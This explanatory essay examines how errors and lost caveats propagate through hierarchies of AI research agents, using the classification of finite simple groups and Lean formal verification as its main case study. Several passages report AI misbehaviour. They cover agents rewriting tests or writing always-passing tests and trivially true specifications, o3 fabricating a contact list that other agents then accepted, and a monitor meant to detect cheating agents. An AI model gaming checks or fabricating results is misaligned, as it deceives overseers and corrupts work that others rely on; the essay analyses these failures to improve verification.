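# How errors spread and are caught in hierarchical teams of automated research agents

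## How research is divided among agents, and how errors pass through it

An AI agent, in this setting, is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and takes in the result. In an agent hierarchy, an agent called the orchestrator splits a task among other agents, called workers, and combines their results. A large hierarchy has several levels, with orchestrators above other orchestrators. Human organisations divide large problems in much the same way. In both, whoever acts on the final conclusion sees very little of the work beneath it, so a mistake near the bottom can reach the top unnoticed.

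*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic layout as a hub with spokes. The orchestrator, at the hub, holds the main task and tracks progress, while the workers generally cannot see the whole task. If the orchestrator divides the problem badly, every worker inherits the flaw and none is in a position to notice it.

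Agents already do a good deal of research, most visibly on AI itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studies how coding agents speed up AI research and where they remain uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development. These completion rates reveal little about hidden errors. The danger lies in the share of results that look finished but are wrong, because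 a task that visibly fails does no harm further up the hierarchy.

There is less evidence on whole teams. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. In these cases the human is the orchestrator. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, consulted companies in several industries and found that deliberately connected agents were rare as of mid-2026, except in coding, where commercial tools launch workers to handle sub-tasks in parallel.

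### One question on its way to the top page

Suppose a company wants to know whether its monitor, a program that reads the transcripts of coding agents, reliably catches agents that cheat on their tasks. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The top orchestrator assigns one lower orchestrator to measure how much cheating the monitor catches and another to measure how often it raises false alarms. The first has one worker collect transcripts of cheating and another run the monitor on them.

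The collecting worker returns 200 transcripts and a note. In 150 of them, an agent rewrote the tests that its code had to pass. The other 50 show a mix of other behaviours that the worker judged to be cheating. The monitor flags all 150 of the first group and 38 of the second, and the worker that ran it passes up only the total, 188 out of 200. The lower orchestrator turns this into "the monitor detects 94% of cheating". The top orchestrator puts that figure beside a false-alarm rate, and a manager reads a single page on which the monitor appears to do well. But the monitor caught only 76% of the cheating that didn't involve rewritten tests, and even that figure depends on 50 labels that nobody checked.

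In mathematics, a lemma is an intermediate result that a larger proof relies on. The word can also describe any intermediate finding in a research project. In the example, the claim that all 200 transcripts show cheating is a lemma, and so is the 94% detection rate. A dependency graph shows which results rely on which others. Here an arrow runs from the labels to the detection rate, and another from the detection rate to the conclusion, which also depends on the false-alarm rate. Anyone who doubts the labels can follow the arrows to find the other results that are in doubt.

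The labels are an unchecked lemma, a result that others rely on although nobody but its author has verified it. A real case occurred in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while helping to organise an event. It asked another agent, a Claude Sonnet model, to look the list up. That agent created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. The case shows that agents can accept a fabrication as fact on very little evidence, but it applies only partly to hierarchies because these agents worked as equals, with no orchestrator over them.

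The change to the worker's note is an example of distillation loss, in which detail, caveats and doubts disappear when work is summarised for the level above. (The training method called distillation is unrelated.) No agent involved wrote anything false about its own step. Sometimes the meaning is lost even though the wording stays the same. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues' 2025 guide, an agent that manages a power grid describes a substation as "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still too fragile for a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and invites residents to resume normal use, which causes another blackout.

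One remedy in the 2026 report is the structured handoff, a fixed form that agents fill in when they pass work on, so that software can spot an empty field. This should help with problems the form's designer foresaw. But a form with a field for the detection rate and none for the make-up of the sample would lose the caveat about the sample every time.

### What Lean checks

Mathematicians have an unusually good tool for dealing with unchecked lemmas, the proof assistant. Proof assistants, such as the widely used Lean, are programs that check every logical step of a proof written in their own language. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in such a language is called formalization. It is laborious because it must include the many steps that a textbook proof leaves to its readers.

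Lean has a great deal of automation, and software of that size has bugs. Lean therefore translates each finished proof into a minimal language and passes it to the kernel, the small core of the program that makes the final check on whether a proof is valid. According to the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel is kept small and separate so that people can verify a proof without trusting the rest of the system. If a bug in the automation produces a bad proof, the kernel should reject it.

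An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, which mathematicians regard as harmless. Users can declare more, but Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is true or consistent with the others. This is dangerous because any statement can be proved from a false one. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual gives a two-line example that declares a false statement as an axiom and then uses it to prove that 2 = 5.

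A Lean user can write "sorry" in place of a proof and carry on with the rest of the project. Lean fills the gap with a special axiom that can prove any statement, so the result is an unchecked lemma. Pechersky and Rute (2022) discussed a small example on the Lean community's forum in which "1 = 2", with "sorry" as its proof, is used to prove "3 = 4".

Lean's editor would mark that second result as proved. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, double check marks appear beside a theorem even when a result it depends on contains "sorry". A separate command traces everything the theorem depends on and prints every axiom used, including the one behind "sorry". This exposes a gap no matter how many levels below the theorem it lies, a check that prose summaries lack.

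The same manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit the system, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends a tool named comparator. A trusted person first writes the statement to be proved, without a proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. It can also run the proof through several independently written kernels, so that a bug would go undetected only if it affected all of them.

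None of this settles whether the formal statement was the right one. A formal statement is faithful if it matches the intended meaning of the informal theorem, but Lean can confirm only that a statement has a proof. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning without any error message. A theorem can also rest on assumptions that are impossible to satisfy. Pechersky gave a lemma that assumes 1 = 2 and concludes that 3 = 4. It is valid, it contains no "sorry", and its list of axioms is empty. The contradiction is easy to see there, but if the assumption were instead a dozen technical conditions that cannot all hold together, a reader may well miss that the theorem never applies.

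Miranda (2026), who builds tools for Lean at Stanford, makes the same point about software in *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research*. Coding agents sometimes write tests that always pass, or prove specifications that are trivially true, and automated checks accept both. A person still has to read the tests and specifications to judge whether they capture what was intended. With Lean, that person can read just the statement and its definitions, often a small part of the whole, and let Lean's kernel check the proof.

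### A model of error and review

The more lemmas a proof depends on, the more likely it is to contain an error. Suppose a theorem needs every one of 1,000 lemmas, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, and that reviewers who find an error correct it without adding new ones. On average, one lemma is wrong, and the chance that all are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

If each of 1,000 lemmas has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors cuts that chance to 0.01%, and the chance that every lemma is right rises to 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. Adding a second reviewer who is equally good and fully independent raises it to about 99%. If the second reviewer has exactly the same blind spots, they miss every error the first one missed, and the chance stays at about 90%.

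| Review | Errors left per 1,000 lemmas, on average | Chance that every lemma is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 37% |
| One reviewer who catches 90% | 0.1 | 90% |
| Two such reviewers, same blind spots | 0.1 | 90% |
| Two, with misses correlated at 0.39 | 0.045 | 96% |
| Two, fully independent | 0.01 | 99% |

The 0.1% error rate is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 1%, the chance that all the lemmas are right without review is about 1 in 23,000.

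Correlated errors are mistakes that several workers or checkers share because they have the same training, methods or assumptions. Language models make many of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that better models may make fewer mistakes yet be worse at catching one another's. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had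 made the same mistake.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent the errors of different models are. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators was taken as the right answer. Kohli calculated the effective number of votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors were independent. Even when the models were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

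The 96% in the table uses Kohli's correlation. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would both miss 1% if they were independent (0.1 × 0.1). A correlation of 0.39 adds about 3.5 percentage points (0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9), so about 4.5% of errors get past both. The correlation fits this case only loosely, because the models date from 2024 and 2025, and people disagree about many of the sentences, whereas a step in a proof is either valid or it isn't. Still, the estimate gives some idea of what to expect from setups like Miranda's, in which agents from three companies review every change to the code. Such a review is probably worth having, though it is probably much less valuable than three independent opinions.

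By contrast, correlated errors among the workers who write the lemmas raise the chance that there are no errors at all. In the extreme case where all 1,000 lemmas are right or wrong together, the theorem has no errors 99.9% of the time, and in the remaining 0.1% none of it can be saved.

The model also assumes that nobody notices an error in the lemma while using it. This may be nearly true for agents. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report cites a study of one agent pipeline in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

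Caveats can be lost each time findings are distilled for the level above. If each of three levels keeps a caveat with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the caveat reaches the top with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. For 90% of caveats to reach the top, each level would have to keep about 97% of those it receives.

Review also takes time. If 40 results arrive each day and reviewers check 10, the backlog grows by 30 a day. After 100 days it holds 3,000 results, and a result that arrives then waits 300 days if reviewers work in order of arrival. This is a verification bottleneck, in which agents produce results faster than reviewers can check them. Other work will go ahead before the checks are done, so most of the backlog will be used as unchecked lemmas. If the reviewer in the model checks only a quarter of the 1,000 lemmas, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 46%, not much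 better than with no review.

Reviewers are under real pressure, though it is hard to measure. Johnston and colleagues report that in June 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much text with the company's AI tools as in November 2025. Text is a poor proxy for results, but people's reading speed has not increased nearly as much. Overloaded reviewers also become less careful. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report describes how people who face a stream of approval requests begin to trust the output and approve by reflex. If a reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, the theorem's chance of being correct falls from 90% to 61%.

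### Repairable and fatal errors

The model's least realistic assumption is that every wrong lemma invalidates the theorem. Many errors can be repaired. Take the false lemma that every continuous function on an interval is bounded. The function 1/x is a counterexample, because it is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 with the endpoints excluded but grows without limit as x approaches 0. If the proof applies the lemma only to intervals that include their endpoints, where it is true, the author can add that condition and the theorem stands. If the proof needs the lemma for 1/x and no other argument can replace it, the error can't be repaired.

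If 19 in 20 errors are repairable, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that the 1,000 lemmas contain no fatal error is 0.99995^1000, or about 95%, even before review. The 37% is the chance that nothing needs fixing, which is much lower than the chance that the theorem is true. Mathematicians have reason to expect mostly repairable errors because they seldom believe a theorem on the strength of its proof alone. They have also worked through examples and know of related results that support it. An agent that searches only for a proof its checker will accept may lack this protection against fatal errors.

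Even repairable errors do harm. Finding and repairing them can take years, and until then the theorem has no complete proof. Nobody can be sure that an error is repairable before repairing it. In the monitor example, relabelling the 50 mixed transcripts takes an afternoon, but whether the manager's conclusion still holds depends on the new labels.

### Why mathematics, and how far the comparison goes

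Errors in mathematics are unusually well documented. Mathematicians state exactly what they claim to have proved and cite the earlier results they use, so later readers can reconstruct much of the dependency graph. Experts mostly agree on what counts as a mistake, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim. Old results also stay in use, so they still get new readers decades later. As a result, researchers can often tell when an error entered the literature, which results relied on it and who found it. In most other fields, a wrong finding tends to fall out of use without anyone establishing what went wrong.

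However, the record contains only the errors that somebody found, so it can show how long a mistake may last but gives at best a lower bound on how common mistakes are.

Mathematicians train in different places and have reputations to protect, whereas workers in an agent hierarchy are often copies of a single model. Reid and colleagues warn in a 2026 report that one flaw can then appear identically across the whole population, which has no parallel in a human workforce. Large human proofs also took years, during which people stumbled on gaps as they taught the material and tried to extend it. A team of agents that writes as many lemmas in a week leaves no time for this. Much research also lacks the clear criterion for a correct result that mathematics has.

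Errors are in some ways easier to study in teams of agents than among human researchers. A hierarchy can log every message and intermediate result, whereas a historian of mathematics has to work from letters and recollections. An investigator can also run the same worker on the same instructions many times and count how often the error recurs.

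## The classification of finite simple groups and its missing part

The classification of finite simple groups is probably the closest pure mathematics has come to a large research hierarchy. More than 100 mathematicians worked on it over about 30 years, and in the final decade one of them, Daniel Gorenstein, planned the work and kept track of it. In 1981 he announced that the proof was complete, but one large part had no finished proof until two other mathematicians supplied one in 2004.

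### What the theorem states

A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to give another member and each has a reverse. A cube, for example, looks the same after any of 24 rotations, and Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) uses these rotations to introduce the idea. Many groups break into smaller ones, much as whole numbers break into primes. The cube's 24 rotations break into three groups of size 2 and one of size 3. A group that doesn't break up any further is simple. (Formally, a subgroup N is normal if gng⁻¹ lies in N for every n in N and every g in the whole group. A simple group has exactly two normal subgroups, itself and the group with one element.)

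The theorem, which Remmert and Waldecker quote in *Big mathematics*, a study of the project's history, lists every finite simple group. Each one is of one of these kinds:

- a cyclic group of prime order, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon;
- an alternating group, which consists of the rearrangements of five or more objects that an even number of swaps can produce;
- a group of Lie type, which in most cases comes from matrices whose entries belong to a finite number system;
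- one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups, which range from 7,920 elements to about 8 × 10⁵³.

Most of the proof is devoted to showing that this list is complete. Ronald Solomon, who spent his career on the problem, compares the list to the periodic table in an interview in *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015). Unlike chemists, who don't try to prove that they have found every element, mathematicians would have to conclude that their proof was wrong if a new finite simple group turned up.

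In the argument, mathematicians suppose that some finite simple group is missing from the list and consider the smallest one. Every simple group inside it is smaller and therefore on the list, which restricts how the missing group can be built. They divide the possible structures into cases and show in each that the group is either already on the list or cannot exist. A single case can take hundreds of pages. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson needed 255 pages to prove that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements. Much of the later work relies on that result.

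The list also kept changing as mathematicians discovered 21 of the 26 sporadic groups between 1965 and 1975, so for most of the project nobody could state the theorem precisely. Remmert and Waldecker cite a 1994 estimate that the proof fills 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages in about 500 articles.

### Gorenstein's programme

Gorenstein presented his 16-step plan in Chicago in June 1972. According to Remmert and Waldecker, he explained which cases the literature already covered, which were still open, where he had an idea of how to proceed and where he expected trouble. In interviews, participants recalled that the plan looked good but completely unrealistic. It still changed how people worked, because a young mathematician could now pick up one case without mastering the whole subject.

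Gorenstein and Koichiro Harada largely finished the first step, on groups in which the prime 2 plays a limited role, in a 461-page paper. Michael Aschbacher took on several steps and found shortcuts for others. Geoffrey Mason worked on the thirteenth step, the quasithin groups.

Members of the project called Gorenstein its "CEO" or "godfather", and they credit him with assigning tasks and tracking progress. But he employed nobody, and mathematicians chose whether to take up a problem. *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, 2021) describes a decentralised network with no managerial team and no clearing house for results. News of progress travelled through conferences, preprints, letters and conversation. Exactly how it reached Gorenstein is still an open question, and Remmert and Waldecker are looking for documents that would answer it.

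Workers in a typical agent hierarchy generally can't see the whole task, but Gorenstein's plan was public, so any of these mathematicians could see how a case fitted into it. It was harder for them to find out the state of somebody else's case, because that required having the right preprints and knowing the right people.

The work went much faster than anyone expected. In June 1976 Jon Alperin wrote to Feit of his feeling "that the ball game is over". Two years later, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Helsinki, Gorenstein argued in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (1978) that the classification was nearing its end. He admitted that one doesn't normally announce a theorem as "almost proved". He expected the proof to cover at least 5,000 journal pages, of which perhaps 80% existed in print or as preprints. The 80% included pages whether or not anyone other than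 their writers had checked them.

### The quasithin case

In the progress report *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2018), Solomon defines a group G as quasithin if e(G) is at most 2. Here e(G) is the largest number k such that some 2-local subgroup of G contains k independent, commuting elements of the same odd prime order. A 2-local subgroup consists of every g in G for which gqg⁻¹ is in Q whenever q is in Q, where Q is a subgroup of G that has more than one element and whose size is a power of 2.

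The thirteenth step dealt with quasithin groups that resemble groups of matrices over number systems whose size is a power of 2. For most such matrix groups, e(G) grows with the size of the matrices, so the quasithin ones are small. Small groups are hard to handle because they often behave differently from the general case. Eleven of the 26 sporadic groups are quasithin, so an undiscovered group could plausibly have been quasithin too.

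There was also a particular reason to distrust proofs that a group can't exist. Ronan, in *The Classification of the finite simple groups*, quotes an article from about 1980 in which John Conway wrote that mathematicians had constructed quite a large number of groups after somebody had "proved" them impossible. When Conway and David Wales tried to construct one of these, the Rudvalis group, which is quasithin, they ran into a contradiction. They condensed it onto one side of a sheet of paper and studied it for days without finding the mistake. Convinced that the group existed, they put the paper aside and constructed the group another way. Conway worried that somebody had wrongly ruled out a similar group that nobody believed in strongly enough to look for again.

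In about 1980, Mason announced his classification of the quasithin groups in a 17-page book chapter. The argument was in a typescript of about 800 pages, which he never published. He distributed it slowly, section by section, and only a few people had copies.

Meanwhile, the project's leaders declared the classification complete. Aschbacher, in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, dated the completion to the summer of 1980 and said that, as far as he could reconstruct, Solomon had supplied the last piece. He also noted that at least another thousand pages had yet to appear in print. Gorenstein settled on a later date, and Elwes (2006), in *An enormous theorem*, quotes him as saying, "In February 1981 the classification of finite simple groups was completed." Habgood-Coote and Tanswell report that an earlier draft gave August 1980, and they find the choice of date hard to understand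 when so many results were still preprints.

Gorenstein had wrong information about Mason's work. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell write that the quasithin classification relied at the time on a faulty proof sketch. It isn't clear who told Gorenstein what. Most likely, specialists took a competent colleague's announcement, backed by a very long manuscript, as a sign that the work was essentially done.

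The few people who had the manuscript were slow to realise it was incomplete, partly because it had reached them in instalments. Aschbacher then wrote a treatment that began where Mason's text stopped and assumed the results Mason said he had proved. This would have closed the gap if Mason's 800 pages had been sound, but lemmas seemed to be missing from them too. Aschbacher, who had read the manuscript only superficially, believed Mason could turn it into a proof with enough work. By then Mason had moved to another field and had no interest in finishing it.

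Aschbacher and Stephen Smith therefore started again. *Quasithin Groups* (1998) dates the start of their work on a new, more general classification to January 1996. In 2001 Solomon wrote in a history of the project that their theorem would probably appear that year or the next. Solomon (2018) recalls in an *Afterword* to that history that the number theorist Serge Lang telephoned to tell him off, arguing that nobody can assert that a theorem will be proved until somebody has proved it. The proof came out in 2004, almost 24 years after the date Gorenstein gave for the completion of the whole theorem. It filled two volumes totaling 1,221 pages and turned up no new simple groups.

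The lemma was therefore true. Mason's proof was unfinished, which is common with hard problems and would have done little harm if everyone had known. The error arose in the report to the coordinator, where an incomplete manuscript was counted as a completed part of the programme. The public announcement then spread the mistake to people who could not detect it. The announcement also shows distillation loss, since Gorenstein's wording contains nothing like Aschbacher's caveat about a thousand unprinted pages.

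Gorenstein could have avoided the mistake by counting a step as finished only after someone other than its author had read a complete manuscript of it. But he would then have had to reopen several other parts of the proof.

### What the reviewers had read

Some of the published papers had also not been fully checked. In 1970 Alperin, Richard Brauer and Gorenstein published a paper of about 260 pages. Paul Fong, who reviewed it for the journal *Mathematical Reviews*, admitted that "he has neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein made a similar admission about a 1969 paper by John Walter. When an interviewer asked him about it in 1981, he replied, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee." Habgood-Coote and Tanswell take both examples from the historian Alma Steingart, who argues that group theorists relied on an author's reputation when they couldn't follow the argument.

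A mathematician's reputation was a reasonable guide to whether a proof was correct, but a poor substitute for checking it. Walter was well known for making mistakes, but specialists used his results anyway. They called such mistakes "local errors", which an expert could correct with known methods and which wouldn't affect the final list of groups. Feit wrote in 1983 that most experts expected any remaining errors to be local.

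These are repairable errors in the earlier model's terms, and the same doubt applies to any that nobody has found yet. Gorenstein raised it himself in 1982. He wrote that most known errors were easy to fix, but that many arguments were ad hoc, and he asked how anyone could be sure they had not missed a configuration leading to a new group. He answered that many people had worked on the subject from different perspectives and would have met any important configuration often enough to notice it.

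Habgood-Coote and Tanswell analyse this as a "coverage-supported" belief, in which someone concludes that a thing hasn't happened because they would have heard about it. Such a belief is reasonable only if reliable people are looking, have had enough time and would report what they found. The last condition is doubtful for errors in mathematics. A new sporadic group would have been a major publication, but mathematicians don't systematically publish errors and usually write to the author to ask whether the mistake matters. In 1981 the quasithin case was missing, and nobody outside a small circle had heard that anything was wrong. The two philosophers conclude that group theorists then may have been justified in believing the proof correct, but could not have known it.

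### Whether a group can know a proof that no member knows

As far as Solomon knows, nobody has read the entire proof. Even Gorenstein couldn't follow every paper in it, and his estimates of its length were vague. In 1980 he put it at 5,000 to 10,000 pages, well below the figure he and two colleagues gave in 1994.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that the group theory community can nevertheless know the proof. They compare this to NASA's knowledge of how to build a space shuttle. The programmers know how to write the software, the chemists know how to make the fuel, and the staff together know how to build the shuttle although no individual does. For the community to know the classification proof, each author has to understand their own part, and some people at the centre have to know how the parts fit together. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think the community met these conditions when Aschbacher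 and Smith finished in 2004.

This seems right as an account of what such knowledge would be, but it is less help in finding out whether a group has it. In 1981 the community was organised much as it was in 2004 and was about as confident, yet one part of the proof was missing. An orchestrator that collects a confident report from each of its workers is in a similar position, because the reports can all be sincere and still not add up to a proof.

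A sceptic can also reject the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formalization, complained that the available proof "still seems to rely on papers which cite papers which never appeared". Habgood-Coote and Tanswell quote him and think his concern is justified. Solomon confirms in his progress report that some of the original articles cited others that were never published. Any result cited from an unpublished paper is an unchecked lemma for a reader who can't obtain the paper or ask its author.

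*A Group Theory of Group Theory* (Steingart, 2012) explains why asking the author mattered. Techniques spread through teaching and informal conversation, and the printed papers were shorthand for arguments that specialists had already gone through in person. A newcomer with only the papers misses those conversations. Steingart calls the resulting danger "uninvention", in which the articles would remain in libraries but the people who knew how to find and combine them would have retired or died. Smith described the same danger in 2015: "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget."

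Uninvention is also a problem for the idea of local errors. An error that counts as local because living experts could fix it may stop being local when they are gone. Agent teams can lose this expertise much sooner. Even if a log preserves every message, once the agents' sessions end, nobody may be left who can explain why they thought a doubtful step was safe.

Remmert and Waldecker put more weight on the coordinator. They doubt that a community working through hundreds of papers could have felt certain it had finished without a plan such as Gorenstein's. The plan gave mathematicians reason to believe that the list was complete, because any unknown group would have to appear in one of the cases. That reason holds only if somebody has dealt with every case. Because mathematicians trusted Gorenstein, they could agree that the work was over, but they also all accepted a mistake in his account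 of the programme.

### How far the theorem's uses tested it

Defenders of the project can point out that the list of groups announced around 1980 was correct. Mathematicians began to rely on it at once and, by their own account, got a great deal out of it. In a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that virtually none of the major problems in finite group theory from before 1980 remained open. Solomon describes further uses in number theory, geometry and the study of polynomials. Defenders can argue that some of this work should have run into trouble if the theorem had been false.

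Using the classification in other proofs tested it less than it might seem. Typically, a mathematician reduces a question to one about simple groups and then checks every family on the list. If a group were missing from the list, the mathematician would not check it, and the argument would appear to work. For example, the classification implies that every finite simple group can be generated by some pair of its elements. An undiscovered group that needed three would make this false, but nobody could notice without first discovering the group. An application can expose a gap only if its conclusion conflicts with something mathematicians know by other means.

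Direct searches for new groups were a better test, since finding one would have made somebody famous. Even so, the people best placed to judge weren't confident that such a search would work. Solomon recalled in 1982 that a colleague had asked Thompson whether, if he arrived in heaven and learned that the classification had missed one group, he would ever find it. Thompson answered that there was "no chance".

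Before a machine check, the best support for the classification came from proofs that used different methods. In 2018 Solomon described three projects that together would give two substantially different treatments of most of the classification. One studies a group through elements whose order is a suitably chosen prime. Another, led by Ulrich Meierfrankenfeld, Bernd Stellmacher and Gernot Stroth, works from a different kind of local structure. The third, Aschbacher's, replaces groups with more abstract objects, called fusion systems, for part of the problem. A mistake in one method is less likely to recur in another, though most of the people involved came from the same small community. The Feit-Thompson theorem had no proof by a different method.

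The experts were right that the list was complete and that the errors were repairable, which vindicates their mathematical judgement. The outcome gives much less support to how they established that the proof was finished, because Gorenstein would have received the same report and made the same announcement if the quasithin case had contained a new group.

### Rewriting the proof

Gorenstein knew that the written proof was in a bad state. By 1982 he and Richard Lyons had decided to rewrite it as a single series of books, and that spring they recruited Solomon. This second-generation proof was meant to correct local errors, use later ideas and supply proofs of "well-known" results that nobody had written down. It could also be much shorter, because its authors knew from the start which groups belonged on the list.

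Gorenstein died in 1992, before the first volume appeared. Six volumes came out between 1994 and 2005, and then none until 2018. Ronan reported a hope that the series would be finished by 2010. In 2018 Solomon hoped for 12 volumes by 2023. Ten were in print by that year, and Inna Capdeboscq co-wrote the latest ones. The series was still unfinished in 2026. The first volume forecast a total of 3,000 to 4,000 pages, but by 2015 Solomon was telling Thomas that it would be 6,000 or 7,000.

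The rewriting has already taken longer than the 30 years of work it set out to tidy up. One reason is that few young mathematicians want to spend years on a theorem that everyone regards as proved. The premature announcement probably made this verification bottleneck worse by removing much of the credit for finishing the work.

Another difficulty is that other proofs now rely on the classification. Solomon gives an example of a statement that would help with one of the remaining cases. It follows from a known theorem, but the proof of that theorem uses the classification, so using it here would be circular. As more researchers rely on an unchecked result, anyone who wants to check it must trace more carefully which other results depend on it.

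The series doesn't replace every part of the original. For the quasithin groups, it cites Aschbacher and Smith, who wrote their volumes with this use in mind. It has also needed its own list of corrections.

### Later errors and the machine check

In his 2004 article, Aschbacher said that mathematicians had found a number of gaps since the 1980s and had closed most of them quickly, with one serious exception, the quasithin case. Others came to light later. In 2008 Harada and Solomon treated a case that earlier authors had accidentally left out, involving larger groups built from M22, one of the sporadic groups. An early calculation had given too small a value for a quantity called the Schur multiplier, which determines how many such groups there are. Some of the groups were therefore left off the list of cases to check, so even a perfect review of every listed case would have missed them.

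Two teams used AI agents to formalize the proof in Lean in 2026. The first, mostly from Tsinghua University, built a system called FormaTheoria. As 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, by August the system had formalized four theorems that the classification needs, including the Feit-Thompson theorem. Fifteen people had taken six years to formalize that theorem by hand. One chain of dependencies in the new version was 458 levels deep. The agents also found that two classic texts used conflicting definitions, which is easy to miss when each text makes sense by itself.

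On October 26 the company Axiom released a complete formal proof of the classification. Its staff had directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the proof follows the first-generation proof and that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. That check settles the doubts about gaps, including those in the quasithin case. Readers still need to confirm that the formal definitions of the groups on the list are faithful.

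The agents found that one of the original arguments was wrong. The Unbalanced Group Theorem is a key step in the classification, and Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was invalid. The proof was by Walter, whose earlier paper Gorenstein and the referee had been unable to follow. It dates from 1986, five years after the classification was supposedly completed, and the mistake in it went uncorrected for 40 years. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a central claim in the proof fails for the group PSL₂(49).

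虎嗅网 reports that the agents found 34 major logical discrepancies in the human proof, or about one every 440 pages if the proof has 15,000. All of them must have been repairable, or at least avoidable, since the theorem now has a complete proof. The earlier model used an invented figure of 19 in 20 for this share. It would be rash to expect as good a record elsewhere, because this theorem had decades of examples and expert scrutiny behind it, and other published lemmas have turned out to be false.

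Walter's error is also hard to call local. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof fixable if experts could easily correct its mistakes without substantial new mathematics. To get around Walter's error, Axiom's team proved a new theorem, named "Preservation of simple tops". Lyons and Solomon, two of the few surviving experts on the original proof, helped the team, which built on Solomon's work from 1976.

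## Published lemmas that stayed wrong or unproved for decades

Gorenstein's plan at least listed the cases that group theorists had to settle. Most of mathematics has no such plan and no coordinator like Gorenstein. A mathematician who needs a result finds it in a journal, cites it and carries on. Nobody keeps a complete record of which results depend on which, and if a cited result turns out to be wrong, nobody is responsible for warning the people who used it.

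### A theorem and its counterexample

Around 1990, Michael Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a proof of Alexander Grothendieck's idea that an algebraic object called an ∞-groupoid can capture everything about a shape that survives stretching and bending. An ∞-groupoid records the shape's points, the paths between them, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations of those deformations, and so on. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that a simple kind, called strict ∞-groupoids, is enough. In these, rules such as (ab)c = a(bc) hold exactly, whereas in general ∞-groupoids they hold only up to a further deformation.

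In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, whose argument implied that the main result of Kapranov and Voevodsky's 1991 paper *∞-groupoids and homotopy types* was false. The surface of an ordinary ball is a counterexample, because the ways of wrapping two- and three-dimensional spheres around it are connected, and a strict groupoid cannot represent that connection.

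Voevodsky (2014) explained in *Univalent Foundations*, the slides of a lecture in Princeton, why he did not accept Simpson's counterexample. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Simpson also could not say which step of their proof was wrong, so the mistake could equally have been in the counterexample. Voevodsky remained sure of his theorem until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson's paper.

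Little work built on the theorem in that time. Voevodsky recalled that Simpson's paper raised enough doubt for other researchers to avoid using the result, but that nobody challenged its authors, who by then had strong reputations. A newcomer who found only the original paper would have had no warning of this doubt.

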